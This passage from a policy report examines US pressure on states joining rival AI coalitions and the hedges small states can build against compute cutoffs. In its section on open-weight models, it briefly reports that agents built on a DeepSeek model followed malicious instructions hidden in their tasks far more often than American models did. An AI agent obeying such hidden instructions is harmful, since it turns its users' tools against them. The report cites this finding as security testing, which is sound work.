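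The draft leaked before anyone had sent it, and a final version sent to 35 governments would probably have leaked too. The department may instead have raised the matter with Astana privately, or decided that the leak was enough. After 14 August, every government on the list knew what Washington was considering, and Washington could still disown the draft.

#### Did anyone hold back?

No state is known to have left either body. It is much harder to establish whether the letter kept any state out of WAICO. Kazakhstan was the only Pax Silica member that had joined WAICO before the leak, when joining carried no announced penalty, so the lack of any known joiners since is weak evidence that the letter deterred the others. Most of them are American allies or close partners that may never have considered joining.

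The Croatian business magazine Lider asked the ministry responsible for digital affairs what it thought of the American demand that allies choose sides, since the European Commission had signed Pax Silica for the whole EU. According to Lider's *SAD traži od saveznika da odaberu stranu u AI utrci*, the ministry replied that the declaration was not binding and merely supplemented EU legislation. It did not mention China or answer the question about choosing sides. The reply does not show whether Croatia had dropped the idea of joining WAICO or had never considered it.

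The EU's signature also makes the proposed rule awkward to apply. Only six of the EU's 27 members had signed Pax Silica individually. If one of the others joined WAICO, Washington would have to exclude the whole EU, do nothing, or devise a penalty for a country that wasn't itself a member.

### Reasons in Washington, Beijing and Astana

Washington's case rests on trust, because it wants Pax Silica to lead to joint projects and common export controls, and members will learn things about one another's supply chains that China would like to know. The official who spoke to Reuters found it difficult to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing one. The Times of Central Asia calls this concern understandable, but asks what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects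 any particular Pax Silica project. Those seem the right questions, but there isn't enough public information to answer them.

According to Reuters, the United States also hoped that making countries choose would deprive China of resources in the race to build the most capable AI. La Prensa's *Pax Silica vs WAICO*, an opinion column, argues that Washington might seek exclusivity because it cannot keep Chinese open-weight models out of a country like Egypt but can ration chips, finance and access to frontier models. The column cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei had offered Egypt data centres with more than 1,400 of its Ascend 950 chips and that Washington was preparing a counter-offer.

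Beijing presents WAICO as a way to cooperate on AI governance and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and Xi has promoted Chinese open-weight models to states that can't afford the leading American ones. China's embassy in Washington responded to the leak by saying it opposed politicising trade and technology. These arguments are weaker because Beijing is itself considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, as Haidar (2026) points out in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*. China is not known to have asked Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica, and it had less reason to, since it was the newcomer looking for members.

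Kazakhstan has long tried to maintain practical relations with every large power without aligning exclusively with any, which its diplomats call a multi-vector policy. It depends on both American and Chinese suppliers, and China is also its neighbour and one of its main trading partners. RUSI says Astana also wants a say in the rules. Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov told Haidar that Kazakhstan was unlikely to give up cooperation with China, though much would depend on how far Washington was prepared to go.

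Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that the two bodies recruit from different levels of one supply chain, so states won't choose sides. This argument fits Kazakhstan, which has minerals to sell to one side and wants affordable models from the other. It fits Japan or the Netherlands less well, because they are near the top of the American chain and have little to gain from WAICO.

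Kazakhstan was also an inconvenient country to punish. La Prensa's columnist argues that expelling it would defeat Pax Silica's purpose, because the framework exists partly to find minerals outside China, and that other countries are more likely to test an ultimatum nobody can enforce. Kazakhstan supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors in 2025, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia. It did not have to threaten to withhold any of it. A country with nothing Washington wanted could not count on the same patience, although Washington would have had less reason to recruit it.

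### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed a further text at a Pax Silica retreat in San Francisco. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is mainly a set of shared definitions. It defines which technologies count as sensitive, including those that would give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage", and which infrastructure counts as critical, from ports to the software that manages them. The signatories also plan working groups, with five proposed, on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and "pro-innovation" policy.

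The signatories did not include the draft letter's rule. They did not promise to stay out of other organisations, and they set no penalties. Bureaucracy Times notes that they did not name China. They called for coordinated efforts against economic coercion, a phrase that presumably refers to Chinese mineral controls but would also describe some American conduct.

Kazakhstan's absence from the ten is weak evidence of a penalty, because the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and ten other members of Pax Silica were also missing. The ten were the seven original signatories and three states that had joined since, and the State Department called the meeting a founders' retreat.

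The pact could still matter to a state that wanted to join a coalition to limit AI, because it creates a smaller group within the framework. If the working groups begin to decide who gets investment or faster customs clearance, members outside the group could miss out on both. In August the State Department invited bids for a system that would offer roughly these benefits, starting in Panama. It would verify sensitive cargo and speed up qualifying shipments, with up to $50 million for a project. Panama belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign the pact in San Francisco, so Washington has not so far reserved such projects for the ten signatories. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmation that the department had awarded the money.

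China's reaction seems harsher than the San Francisco declaration deserved. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the group "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the supply chain. India joined the declaration but none of WAICO's founding texts. It evidently thought the American group worth joining, though its relations with China also gave it reasons to do so.

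### How close this comes to an AI-limit coalition

WAICO's members want more access to AI and have not publicly committed to cap training runs or ban weapons, so WAICO is not a coalition to limit AI. Washington objected to it because China leads it. Washington might not object to a treaty written by Norway, Kenya and Chile, or it might object more strongly if the treaty required American companies to change what they do.

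The phrase about "expectations" that conflict with American ones could nevertheless cover a treaty of that kind. The Opportunity Statement and the planned working group on innovation both point away from binding limits, so an official who disliked a cap on training could say that it contradicted them. The experience of Finland and Norway is slight evidence against this. Both belong to Pax Silica, and their leaders launched the appeal for control of frontier models in September, a month after the leak. No American penalty for that is known, but the appeal was not binding.

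The reported penalty was also mild. A state excluded from Pax Silica would lose a place in a non-binding framework and a chance at shared investments. Nobody is reported to have threatened to cut off Kazakhstan's supply of Nvidia chips or cancel the planned Google node. In the terms used earlier, this was a withheld reward, and V was probably much smaller than the value of the chips.

Kazakhstan could not be sure that it would face only the stated penalty, because the State Department, whose officials drafted the letter, also has a say in chip licences, and the Ekibastuz site will need many of them. A cautious minister might have taken the letter as a hint about those licences even if its drafters did not intend one. If so, Kazakhstan's decision to stay in both bodies is somewhat better evidence of resolve than the stated penalty suggests.

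### The carbon price for shipping

The threats in the shipping case were much heavier, and the US government made them publicly. Member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, had negotiated the Net-Zero Framework, which would have required ships above 5,000 gross tonnage to cut their greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used. Owners would have paid between $100 and $380 for each tonne of emissions above the limits. The money would have gone into a fund to help pay for cleaner fuels and support poorer countries.

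In April 2025 the states approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. American delegates had left the negotiations. Adoption required a second vote that October, in which two-thirds of the voting parties to the relevant convention had to support it. The April vote was well above that level, with about 80% of the yes and no votes in favor.

A week before the October vote was due, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation issued a joint statement listing what they might do to countries that supported the framework. They might block ships flying their flags from American ports or charge the ships extra fees. They might also restrict visas for ships' crews, penalise companies in government contracts, and sanction officials who sponsored what the secretaries called activist climate policies. American officials had also raised the possibility of tariffs. On 16 October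 President Trump wrote on his social network that the United States would not stand for the framework and told countries to vote no.

The threatened measures were well designed to reach different kinds of states. Port fees worry countries with large shipping registers, such as Liberia and Panama. Visa limits hurt countries whose citizens work as seafarers, above all the Philippines, and tariffs hurt nearly all other states. Sanctions on officials would have affected delegates personally, much as they did the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Some delegates complained afterwards that American officials had pressured them individually during the meeting.

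#### The count

On 17 October the delegates voted to adjourn for a year instead of voting on the framework. Saudi Arabia proposed the adjournment, which needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. It would have failed if five of the 57 had voted against it.

Several governments had changed position since April. China, which had voted for the framework in the spring, voted in the autumn to delay it. Japan and South Korea had also approved it but now abstained. According to press reports, Caribbean states such as the Bahamas also switched to supporting delay. Most EU members voted against postponement, but Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, broke with the common EU position and abstained.

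The two counts are not directly comparable because 103 states took part in April, including those that abstained, and 127 took part in October. The opposing side grew from 16 to 57, so at least 41 of the 57 had backed the framework in April, abstained, or not taken part. The published totals don't show how many came from each group, and a state that took part for the first time in October was not necessarily responding to US threats.

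Some states had reasons besides the threats to vote for delay. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had opposed the framework from the start. Some shipowners complained that the rules for cleaner fuels were unfinished, and governments disagreed about who would receive the money. It is hard to describe China as coerced, since it had spent that year answering American tariffs with its own controls. It also builds more ships than any other country and exports more by sea, so it had its own reasons to want more time. Coercion is a more plausible explanation for Japan and South Korea, which abstained. Both were negotiating trade terms with the United States that autumn, and both depend on its protection. Abstaining let them avoid a quarrel without openly rejecting a policy they had supported.

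Delay also made it easy to yield, because a minister who had backed the framework for years could vote to adjourn and tell voters that it only needed more work. Sweden's government had used an inquiry in much the same way when it considered the nuclear ban. A motion to reject the framework might well have done worse, because it would have forced those ministers to reverse their position in public.

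Governments could still adopt the framework after the adjournment, and talks were due to resume in late 2026. The October vote is therefore evidence only of what the threats helped to achieve in one week. If governments adopted the same rules a year later, the United States would have gained a delay, which may be valuable to a government that expects to be able to make threats again.

The vote also does not show whether Washington would have carried out its threats. Because the framework was not adopted, Washington never had to decide whether to charge port fees to 49 governments at once, including most of the EU. The case therefore does not prove that states are safer from retaliation in a large coalition.

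### Military AI in A Coruña

Many states hesitated to sign the declaration at the February 2026 summit on responsible AI in the military domain in A Coruña, Spain, but there were no reported threats. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. The United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a modest blueprint for action at the previous summits.

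The 2026 text was not binding either. Its signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear military chains of command. They agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves each government to decide what to share.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about those relations in the coming months, had made some countries hesitant to sign. Reuters did not name the countries, and nobody described an American warning. These governments may have anticipated displeasure that nobody had expressed, and lists of threats leave out such cases.

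The same remarks have another plausible meaning. A European government that doubts American protection may expect to have to defend itself, and so may want fewer restrictions on its own weapons. On that reading, the tension made the declaration itself less attractive, and fear of American anger played no part. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans suggested something similar when he described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones to accept them. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, gave the simpler explanation that some states were uncomfortable because the policies had become more concrete.

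The list of signatories is also evidence against a general fear of Washington. Britain, Germany, France, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea, all American allies, signed. Ukraine also signed, less than a year after the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it. These states either expected no penalty or thought a non-binding text too minor to attract one.

### Comparing the three

| Case | States under pressure | Penalty | How it became public | Result |
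|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price for shipping, October 2025 | All supporters of the framework | Port fees, tariffs, visa limits, sanctions on officials | Ministers' statement and a presidential post | Decision postponed for a year, 57 to 49 |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | None named | None reported | Delegates' remarks to Reuters | 35 of 85 attending states signed |
| Draft letter on WAICO, August 2026 | 35 partners, in practice Kazakhstan | Exclusion from Pax Silica | Leak | Kazakhstan known to be in both bodies in October |

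The heaviest and most public threat had the largest visible effect, but the cases differ in too many other ways to show that the threat's weight or publicity was the reason. The shipping states had to decide on a fixed day, while Kazakhstan had already joined both bodies and could wait. The United States also had allies in the shipping case, including Saudi Arabia, that would have opposed the framework without being asked.

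Whether Washington pressures states over an agreement may depend more on how the agreement would affect the United States than on how loudly Washington objects. Shipowners would have had to pay the carbon price on voyages to ports in participating countries regardless of Washington's position, so the framework directly threatened American companies and exporters. WAICO places no obligations on American companies, and the A Coruña principles applied only to those who signed. If this pattern holds, a treaty that limits only what its members do themselves would provoke less pressure than one that made foreign companies meet its standards before selling to them. Advocates of the second kind want it because it would affect companies in states that stay out, so the feature that makes a coalition effective may also provoke threats against it.

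An AI-limit coalition would have another advantage over the supporters of the shipping agreement. The IMO makes rules for all its members, so the United States only had to find enough votes to stop everyone. Twelve states writing their own treaty wouldn't need approval from the other 180. The United States would have to persuade them one at a time, and a state that gave way would weaken the treaty without ending it, unless its departure left too few members for the treaty to enter into force.

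European behaviour in October 2025 is the best evidence in these cases that a group can hold together. Most EU governments voted against delaying the framework even though Washington had threatened them too, whereas it had exempted its close allies in its campaign against the International Criminal Court. The EU governments had agreed a common position, and they wanted the framework more than most because the EU already charged ships for emissions on voyages to its ports. Japan, South Korea and most of the island states had no such bloc behind them. A port fee or tariff would have been serious for those island states, and each of their votes counted as much as Germany's.

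## Hedges a single state can build

The island states that Washington threatened over the shipping agreement had no bloc to support them. A small state that wants to join an AI-limit coalition may be equally alone, but it can still prepare. Most hedges raise *s*, the share of lost access that the state could replace. Supplying something the leading state needs lowers *q*, the chance of a cutoff. Some governments do the opposite of hedging and tie themselves so closely to one leading state that they don't expect it to punish them.

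| Hedge | What it replaces | Cost | Time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing centre at home | Rented foreign compute | Tens of millions of dollars for a small reserve, billions for a training site | One to three years | Needs new foreign chips, and an enemy can bomb it |
| Second chip supplier | Future chip deliveries | Weaker chips and extra engineers | A year or more | May anger the first supplier |
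| Open-weight model run locally | Hosted models | Staff, and chips to run it | Months | Falls behind newer models |
| Contract terms | Time to leave a cloud | Possibly a higher price | Next renewal | A government order overrides them |
| Pooled capacity | Rented compute and backup sites | A share of a joint centre | Several years | Partners often have the same supplier |

### Computing centres on home soil

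A government that runs a computing centre with its own staff has no account there for a foreign company to close, and a cutoff no longer stops its services on the same day.

A domestically owned data centre still depends on the United States, because nearly all such centres run on American chips. Washington can block further deliveries, and the November 2026 rule also covers chips delivered long ago if the operator begins to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. US export controls often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but the data-centre rule does not, according to Morrison Foerster. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn the buyer that a later switch to a restricted use would need American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chatham House reports that the Chip Security Act,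 a bill that was moving through Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. Sanctions on the operator could also end software updates and repairs.

#### Europe

In July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven "AI gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. Public funds would supply up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion. So far only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and member states are expected to match it.

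Most of the remaining EU money depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians have not yet agreed on. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a Bulgarian report, adds that the public money pays only for chips, so companies must fund buildings, networks, staff and electricity themselves. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

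Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were first due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budgets. The deadline for the larger sites moved to 3 December. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that she hoped projects could start within a year, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

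Finding customers may be harder than finding money. The tender calls for sites to split their computing equally between training models and running them, but industry experts told the news portal Reporter, Fakti's source, that customers want about 30% for training and 70% for running models. Few European companies want to rent machines to train their own models. Customers or taxpayers must keep paying for a centre built as a hedge, even in years when the hedge isn't needed.

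The gigafactories' chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). The letters make supply more likely in ordinary times, but the companies cannot promise that the US government will grant export licences.

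#### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has moved faster. In May 2025 it broke ground on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus around it the largest such deployment outside the United States. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the work had progressed. At full load the cluster would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, so state companies are adding power stations, including a $980 million gas plant to supply data centres.

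The Emirates has had to plan for wartime attacks on its data centres, which European planners have not. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres there, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones in the country. That month Reuters reported that the Emirates was redesigning the planned campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground halls, air defences and duplicate power supplies. A dispersed network is harder to destroy, but each site needs its own grid connection and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

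Saudi Arabia is carrying out its programme through Humain, a company owned by the state's Public Investment Fund and, since November 2026, the oil company Aramco. Humain plans three gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and has agreed up to $667 million of financing with a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that Humain also expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, but that 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Capacity reserved by an American company would be of little use to Saudi ministries in a dispute with Washington.

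#### Asia

In 2025 the South Korean government gave three domestic cloud companies 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion, to buy and run some 13,000 Nvidia chips for universities, start-ups and public projects. India approved a five-year AI programme worth about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion, in March 2024. It aimed to offer 10,000 chips, and by late 2025 researchers and companies could rent about 38,000. Private Indian firms own most of these chips, and the government subsidises access to them. Both programmes got chips into use within about two years, much faster than the gigafactories, partly because the chips went into existing data centres.

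Malaysia has attracted far more capacity than either programme. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the country's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Much of it was for foreign customers, including 628 megawatts for ByteDance. Malaysia gains rent, jobs and tax from these sites, but they hardly raise its self-sufficiency.

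### A second chip supplier

A second supplier protects future chip deliveries, which a home computing centre does not. Buying from AMD or Qualcomm as well as Nvidia guards against one company's shortages or prices, but all three companies' chips need the same American approvals (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026). Designing chips at home helps little if TSMC makes them, because American rules also control what leaves its factories.

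Huawei is the only large supplier outside Washington's direct control, but buying from it carries legal risk. On 13 May 2025, the day BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips could break American export law. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licence. American rules forbid people to buy, use or service an item if they know that someone broke the rules to produce it. BIS had first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but it soon softened the wording.

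The following week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend processors, and her office withdrew the remarks within a day without explaining why. The case is therefore only suggestive, but the warning gave Malaysia an obvious reason to worry about its Nvidia orders. Hedging is riskiest for the countries that buy the most from the United States, which also have the most to protect.

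A state that added Huawei chips as a hedge would need engineers to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips and maintain two versions of it. CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei was one to two generations behind in chip performance. Huawei's output is also small, and Beijing could withhold the chips for its own reasons.

A NATO member that bought Huawei chips would probably lose more in American goodwill than it gained in security. A country that already receives little from the United States has less to lose. As a compromise, a country could spend a few million dollars testing an open-weight model on a small number of Chinese chips at a university, to learn how long a switch would take.

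### Open-weight models kept at home

A state can easily store a model, since one with a trillion parameters at eight bits each takes up about a terabyte and fits on a cheap disk. To use it during a cutoff, the government also needs chips that can run it, engineers who know how to serve it to thousands of people, and software that already works with it. A tax office that has built its systems around an American company's model must test the substitute on its own documents before the cutoff.

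Licences can also restrict who may use a model. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not grant companies based in the EU the right to use it directly, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many models under licences with almost no restrictions. A government should therefore archive the licence with the weights.

Security is harder to check. In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre reported that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks as agents built on leading American models. The centre belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American products, but outsiders can repeat such tests because the weights are public. Careful filtering can reduce the problem, though it probably can't remove it.

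Some states train their own open models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, along with its training recipe and a description of its data. It was well behind the best open-weight models, but Switzerland knows how it was made and can retrain it. South Korea runs a contest that pays companies to build models from scratch, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver's cloud subsidiary partly because its entry reused a component from Alibaba's model. Requiring companies to build from scratch protects Korea from hidden faults in foreign components, but a country that only wants insurance against a cutoff would do better to start from the best open weights available, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

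#### What a two-year reserve would cost

Suppose a country of ten million people wants to keep an open-weight model running for essential services for two years without any foreign supplier. The model would serve 100,000 officials, doctors and police officers. Each makes 20 requests a day, and each reply is 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words. If 15% of the requests arrive in the busiest hour, the system must generate about 83,000 tokens a second during that hour.

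DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its servers, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, wrote an average of 14,800 tokens a second. At that rate six servers would be enough. Reading long documents takes more machines, and a ministry's engineers would probably run them less efficiently than DeepSeek's, so a cautious planner might allow 25 servers. Agents, which call a model many times to finish one task, could use far more, for instance to search government software for flaws. A reserve of 125 servers, or 1,000 chips, would leave 100 servers for agents. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold a trillion-parameter model with room to spare.

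Hardware prices vary widely. The Saudi fund is lending Humain up to 1.1 billion riyals, about $293 million, for chips that draw 25 megawatts. According to The National, another Humain site needs 14 megawatts for about 6,000 B300 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 25 megawatts would power roughly 10,700 chips, and the loan would come to about $27,000 per chip, though it may not cover the full price. The South Korean purchase works out at about $80,000 per chip, including installation and some operating costs.

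A government under embargo could not order spare parts, so it would have to buy them in advance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it recorded 220 faults in the processors or their memory over 54 days, a rate of about 9% of the chips a year. Many of those chips probably only needed a restart, so storing 200 spares, enough to replace one chip in ten each year, looks cautious.

| Item | Assumption | Low | High |
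|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips with servers | $27,000 or $80,000 each | $27 million | $80 million |
| 200 spares | Same prices | $5 million | $16 million |
| Electricity for two years | 2.9 megawatts with cooling, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $10 million | $10 million |
| Data-centre space | $180 per kilowatt a month | $10 million | $10 million |
| 25 staff | $150,000 a year each | $8 million | $8 million |
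| Total | | $60 million | $124 million |

The prices for electricity, space and staff are assumptions for a fairly rich country, but doubling all three would add only $28 million. The reserve would cost each resident between $6 and $12 over two years. The planned site at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan, at $10 billion, would cost at least 80 times as much as the reserve. Many states that could not afford to compete in AI could therefore afford a reserve to protect essential services.

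If nobody uses the reserve until an emergency, staff will discover problems only then, such as expired passwords or a model that can't read a hospital's files. To prevent this, universities could use the reserve in normal times, on the condition that the government can take it back, and ministries could work from it for one day every few months. The reserve could also become outdated. CSIS cites an estimate that chip performance doubles about every 1.9 years, so after two years the government could do the same work with about half as many new chips, if it could still buy them.

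### Contracts that buy time

The reserve could run a language model, but it would not replace the payroll systems, email and patient records that many governments keep on American clouds. A government needs warning and a copy of its data to move these services and records. It can ask for both when it next renews a contract, perhaps at a slightly higher price.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has barred cloud providers from requiring more than two months' notice from customers that want to switch, and has required them to keep a customer's data available for at least 30 days after the move. But these rules are for customers that choose to leave, so a government that wants six months' notice before its provider leaves has to negotiate it.

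No contract can make an American company break American law, and suppliers usually reserve the right to suspend service at once if a government orders it. A clause requiring notice before a cutoff is therefore most useful in cases like Nayara's, where there was no American order. It would not have helped foreign users of Fable 5, who lost the model within hours of an official letter.

Technical arrangements work better than promises because they are in place before any dispute. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. The partners could then keep a system running after Microsoft withdrew, if they had rehearsed doing so. Data is easier to protect, because a government can copy it to another provider every night. The customers who lost data in the Emirates would have needed a copy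 elsewhere, whatever their contracts guaranteed.

The second copy can also be in another country. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. Gulf governments have discussed similar "digital embassies", though none has one yet, according to EnterpriseAM. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told the outlet that accepting sensitive work it cannot inspect is a lot to ask of a host. A host willing to store another state's databases might hesitate over machines running that state's military AI.

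### Capacity shared with other middle powers

Sharing computers lets a state use machines it could not afford alone, and a site abroad keeps some of its computing safe from bombs and power failures at home. ECFR proposes that the EU open its gigafactories to other middle powers in return for money and access to their computing, such as Britain's public research computers or the capacity Canada is planning. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice.

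The closest working example so far is in Europe, where eighteen EU states have agreed to jointly buy computing time from the AI gigafactories. A bidding group led by the Swedish company Telia, with Nokia and others, wants to spread a single gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden so that it doesn't depend on one site or supplier, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Deutsche Telekom is considering its own bid but remains wary of the economics.

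Sharing causes delays because every parliament has its own budget calendar, and the slowest can hold up the rest. It also fails as a hedge if all the partners depend on the same supplier, since an American restriction on advanced chips could affect Oulu, Tallinn and Valmiera on the same day. A partner that uses Chinese chips would help in that case, but it would expose the group to the legal risk described in the BIS warning.

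Partners that promise each other spare capacity may also all need it at once if a leading state cuts them off together. CSIS thought in 2025 that countries in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule might build their own "Third Way", a modest set of AI technology to make them less dependent on Washington. Washington withdrew the rule four months later, and no such bloc has appeared. This suggests that governments lose interest in expensive alternatives once the pressure eases.

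### What smaller states could withhold

A state can try to make a cutoff damaging to the other side instead of replacing what it might lose. Some smaller states supply things that chip makers need, but they can withhold them only if the law allows it, and most of their export control laws were written to keep weapons technology from spreading. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compares the main laws and finds that American allies can generally control items beyond those on the international lists, but have few of the broad powers that Washington and Beijing use.

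**The Netherlands** relies on Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. It used the article in June 2023 to require licences for advanced chip-making machines. A minister could in theory refuse licences for American factories under the same rule, but would have to explain how selling to Intel endangered public security. The Dutch also lack a quicker option, which would be to withhold the frequent servicing that ASML's machines need. The allied countries in CSIS's study restrict services only in connection with weapons of mass destruction.

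The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is better suited to this kind of pressure. It lets the EU restrict exports, services and other trade with a country that uses economic threats to force a policy change. National governments must first find, by qualified majority, that coercion took place. That would be straightforward if a president had posted the threat publicly, but hard if a chip licence were merely late. The EU is not known to have used the instrument, even after the chip threat of August 2025.

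**Japan** used a 1949 trade law in 2023 to require export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it had tightened export licensing of three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed. CSIS reports that the World Bank later found Japanese firms had moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. Unlike the United States, Japan had no rule controlling its technology abroad, so its own companies undid the pressure. Japan restored South Korea's trusted status in 2023.

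**South Korea** could do great damage by withholding memory chips. Its law on industrial technology lets officials block some transfers abroad, though they have mostly used it to protect Korean know-how. American rules that cover Korean-made memory can stop sales to China but cannot force Korean companies to sell to Nvidia. The main obstacle is the cost to Korea, since semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025 and American companies are among the biggest buyers of its best memory.

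**Taiwan** has used chips as leverage. In September 2025 it announced licence requirements for 47 products, including chips, going to South Africa, which had demanded that Taiwan move its representative office out of the capital. It suspended the measure two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. Taiwan's law allows quick action against one country, but South Africa has no military obligation to Taiwan. Using the same power against the United States would endanger arms supplies that Taiwan may need to survive.

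**Mineral exporters** need less elaborate laws, because governments usually control mining rights and can stop shipments by decree. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise prices, then replaced the ban with quotas that October. The price more than doubled, but Congo lost months of export income. Trade law did little to constrain Indonesia. When a World Trade Organization panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore in 2022, Indonesia appealed to a body that no longer has judges. Neither metal is a chokepoint for AI chips, so these cases show that a mineral exporter can restrict supply, but not that it could change US policy on AI.

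A threat also gives the target time to prepare. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls on chip-making equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. China imported $5 billion of this equipment that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A state that threatened the United States would presumably set off a similar rush to buy, and its own companies would profit from the sales.

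Counter-leverage is therefore most useful when it is left unspoken. The Dutch government can benefit without ever threatening ASML's customers, as long as officials in Washington remember that they may soon need Dutch cooperation on China. If it carried out such a threat, it would lose sales, anger an ally and encourage competitors, and the move would be hard to repeat. In 2022, China's ambassador warned the Dutch of "consequences" for following American controls, so a state in this position may have to withstand pressure from both the United States and China.

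### The case for staying close to one supplier

Every hedge costs money that a government could spend on using AI, and the cheapest way to get the best technology may be to become a partner the leading state wants to keep. ECFR prefers building capacity but accepts that a special relationship with the United States or China is one way to obtain frontier AI. The Gulf states have taken this route most openly.

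In return, a rule of July 2026 moved the Emirates into a group of countries with close American allies and let G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. It also gave eight American companies licence-free status for their Emirati sites. The state-backed Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is building data centres in New York and Minneapolis. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, so Washington would hurt its own firms by reversing course. He argues that the Gulf will gain autonomy over time because it is an integral part of America's computing network.

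The argument has some force, and the earlier model can be used to show how a state can do better by not hedging. Suppose a well-hedged state has V = 8 and s = 0.7 and faces a 0.3 chance of a cutoff, so its expected loss is 0.72. A close partner receives twice as much access (V = 16) and can replace little of it (s = 0.2), but its chance of a cutoff is only 0.02. Its expected loss is 0.26, and it has better technology in the meantime.

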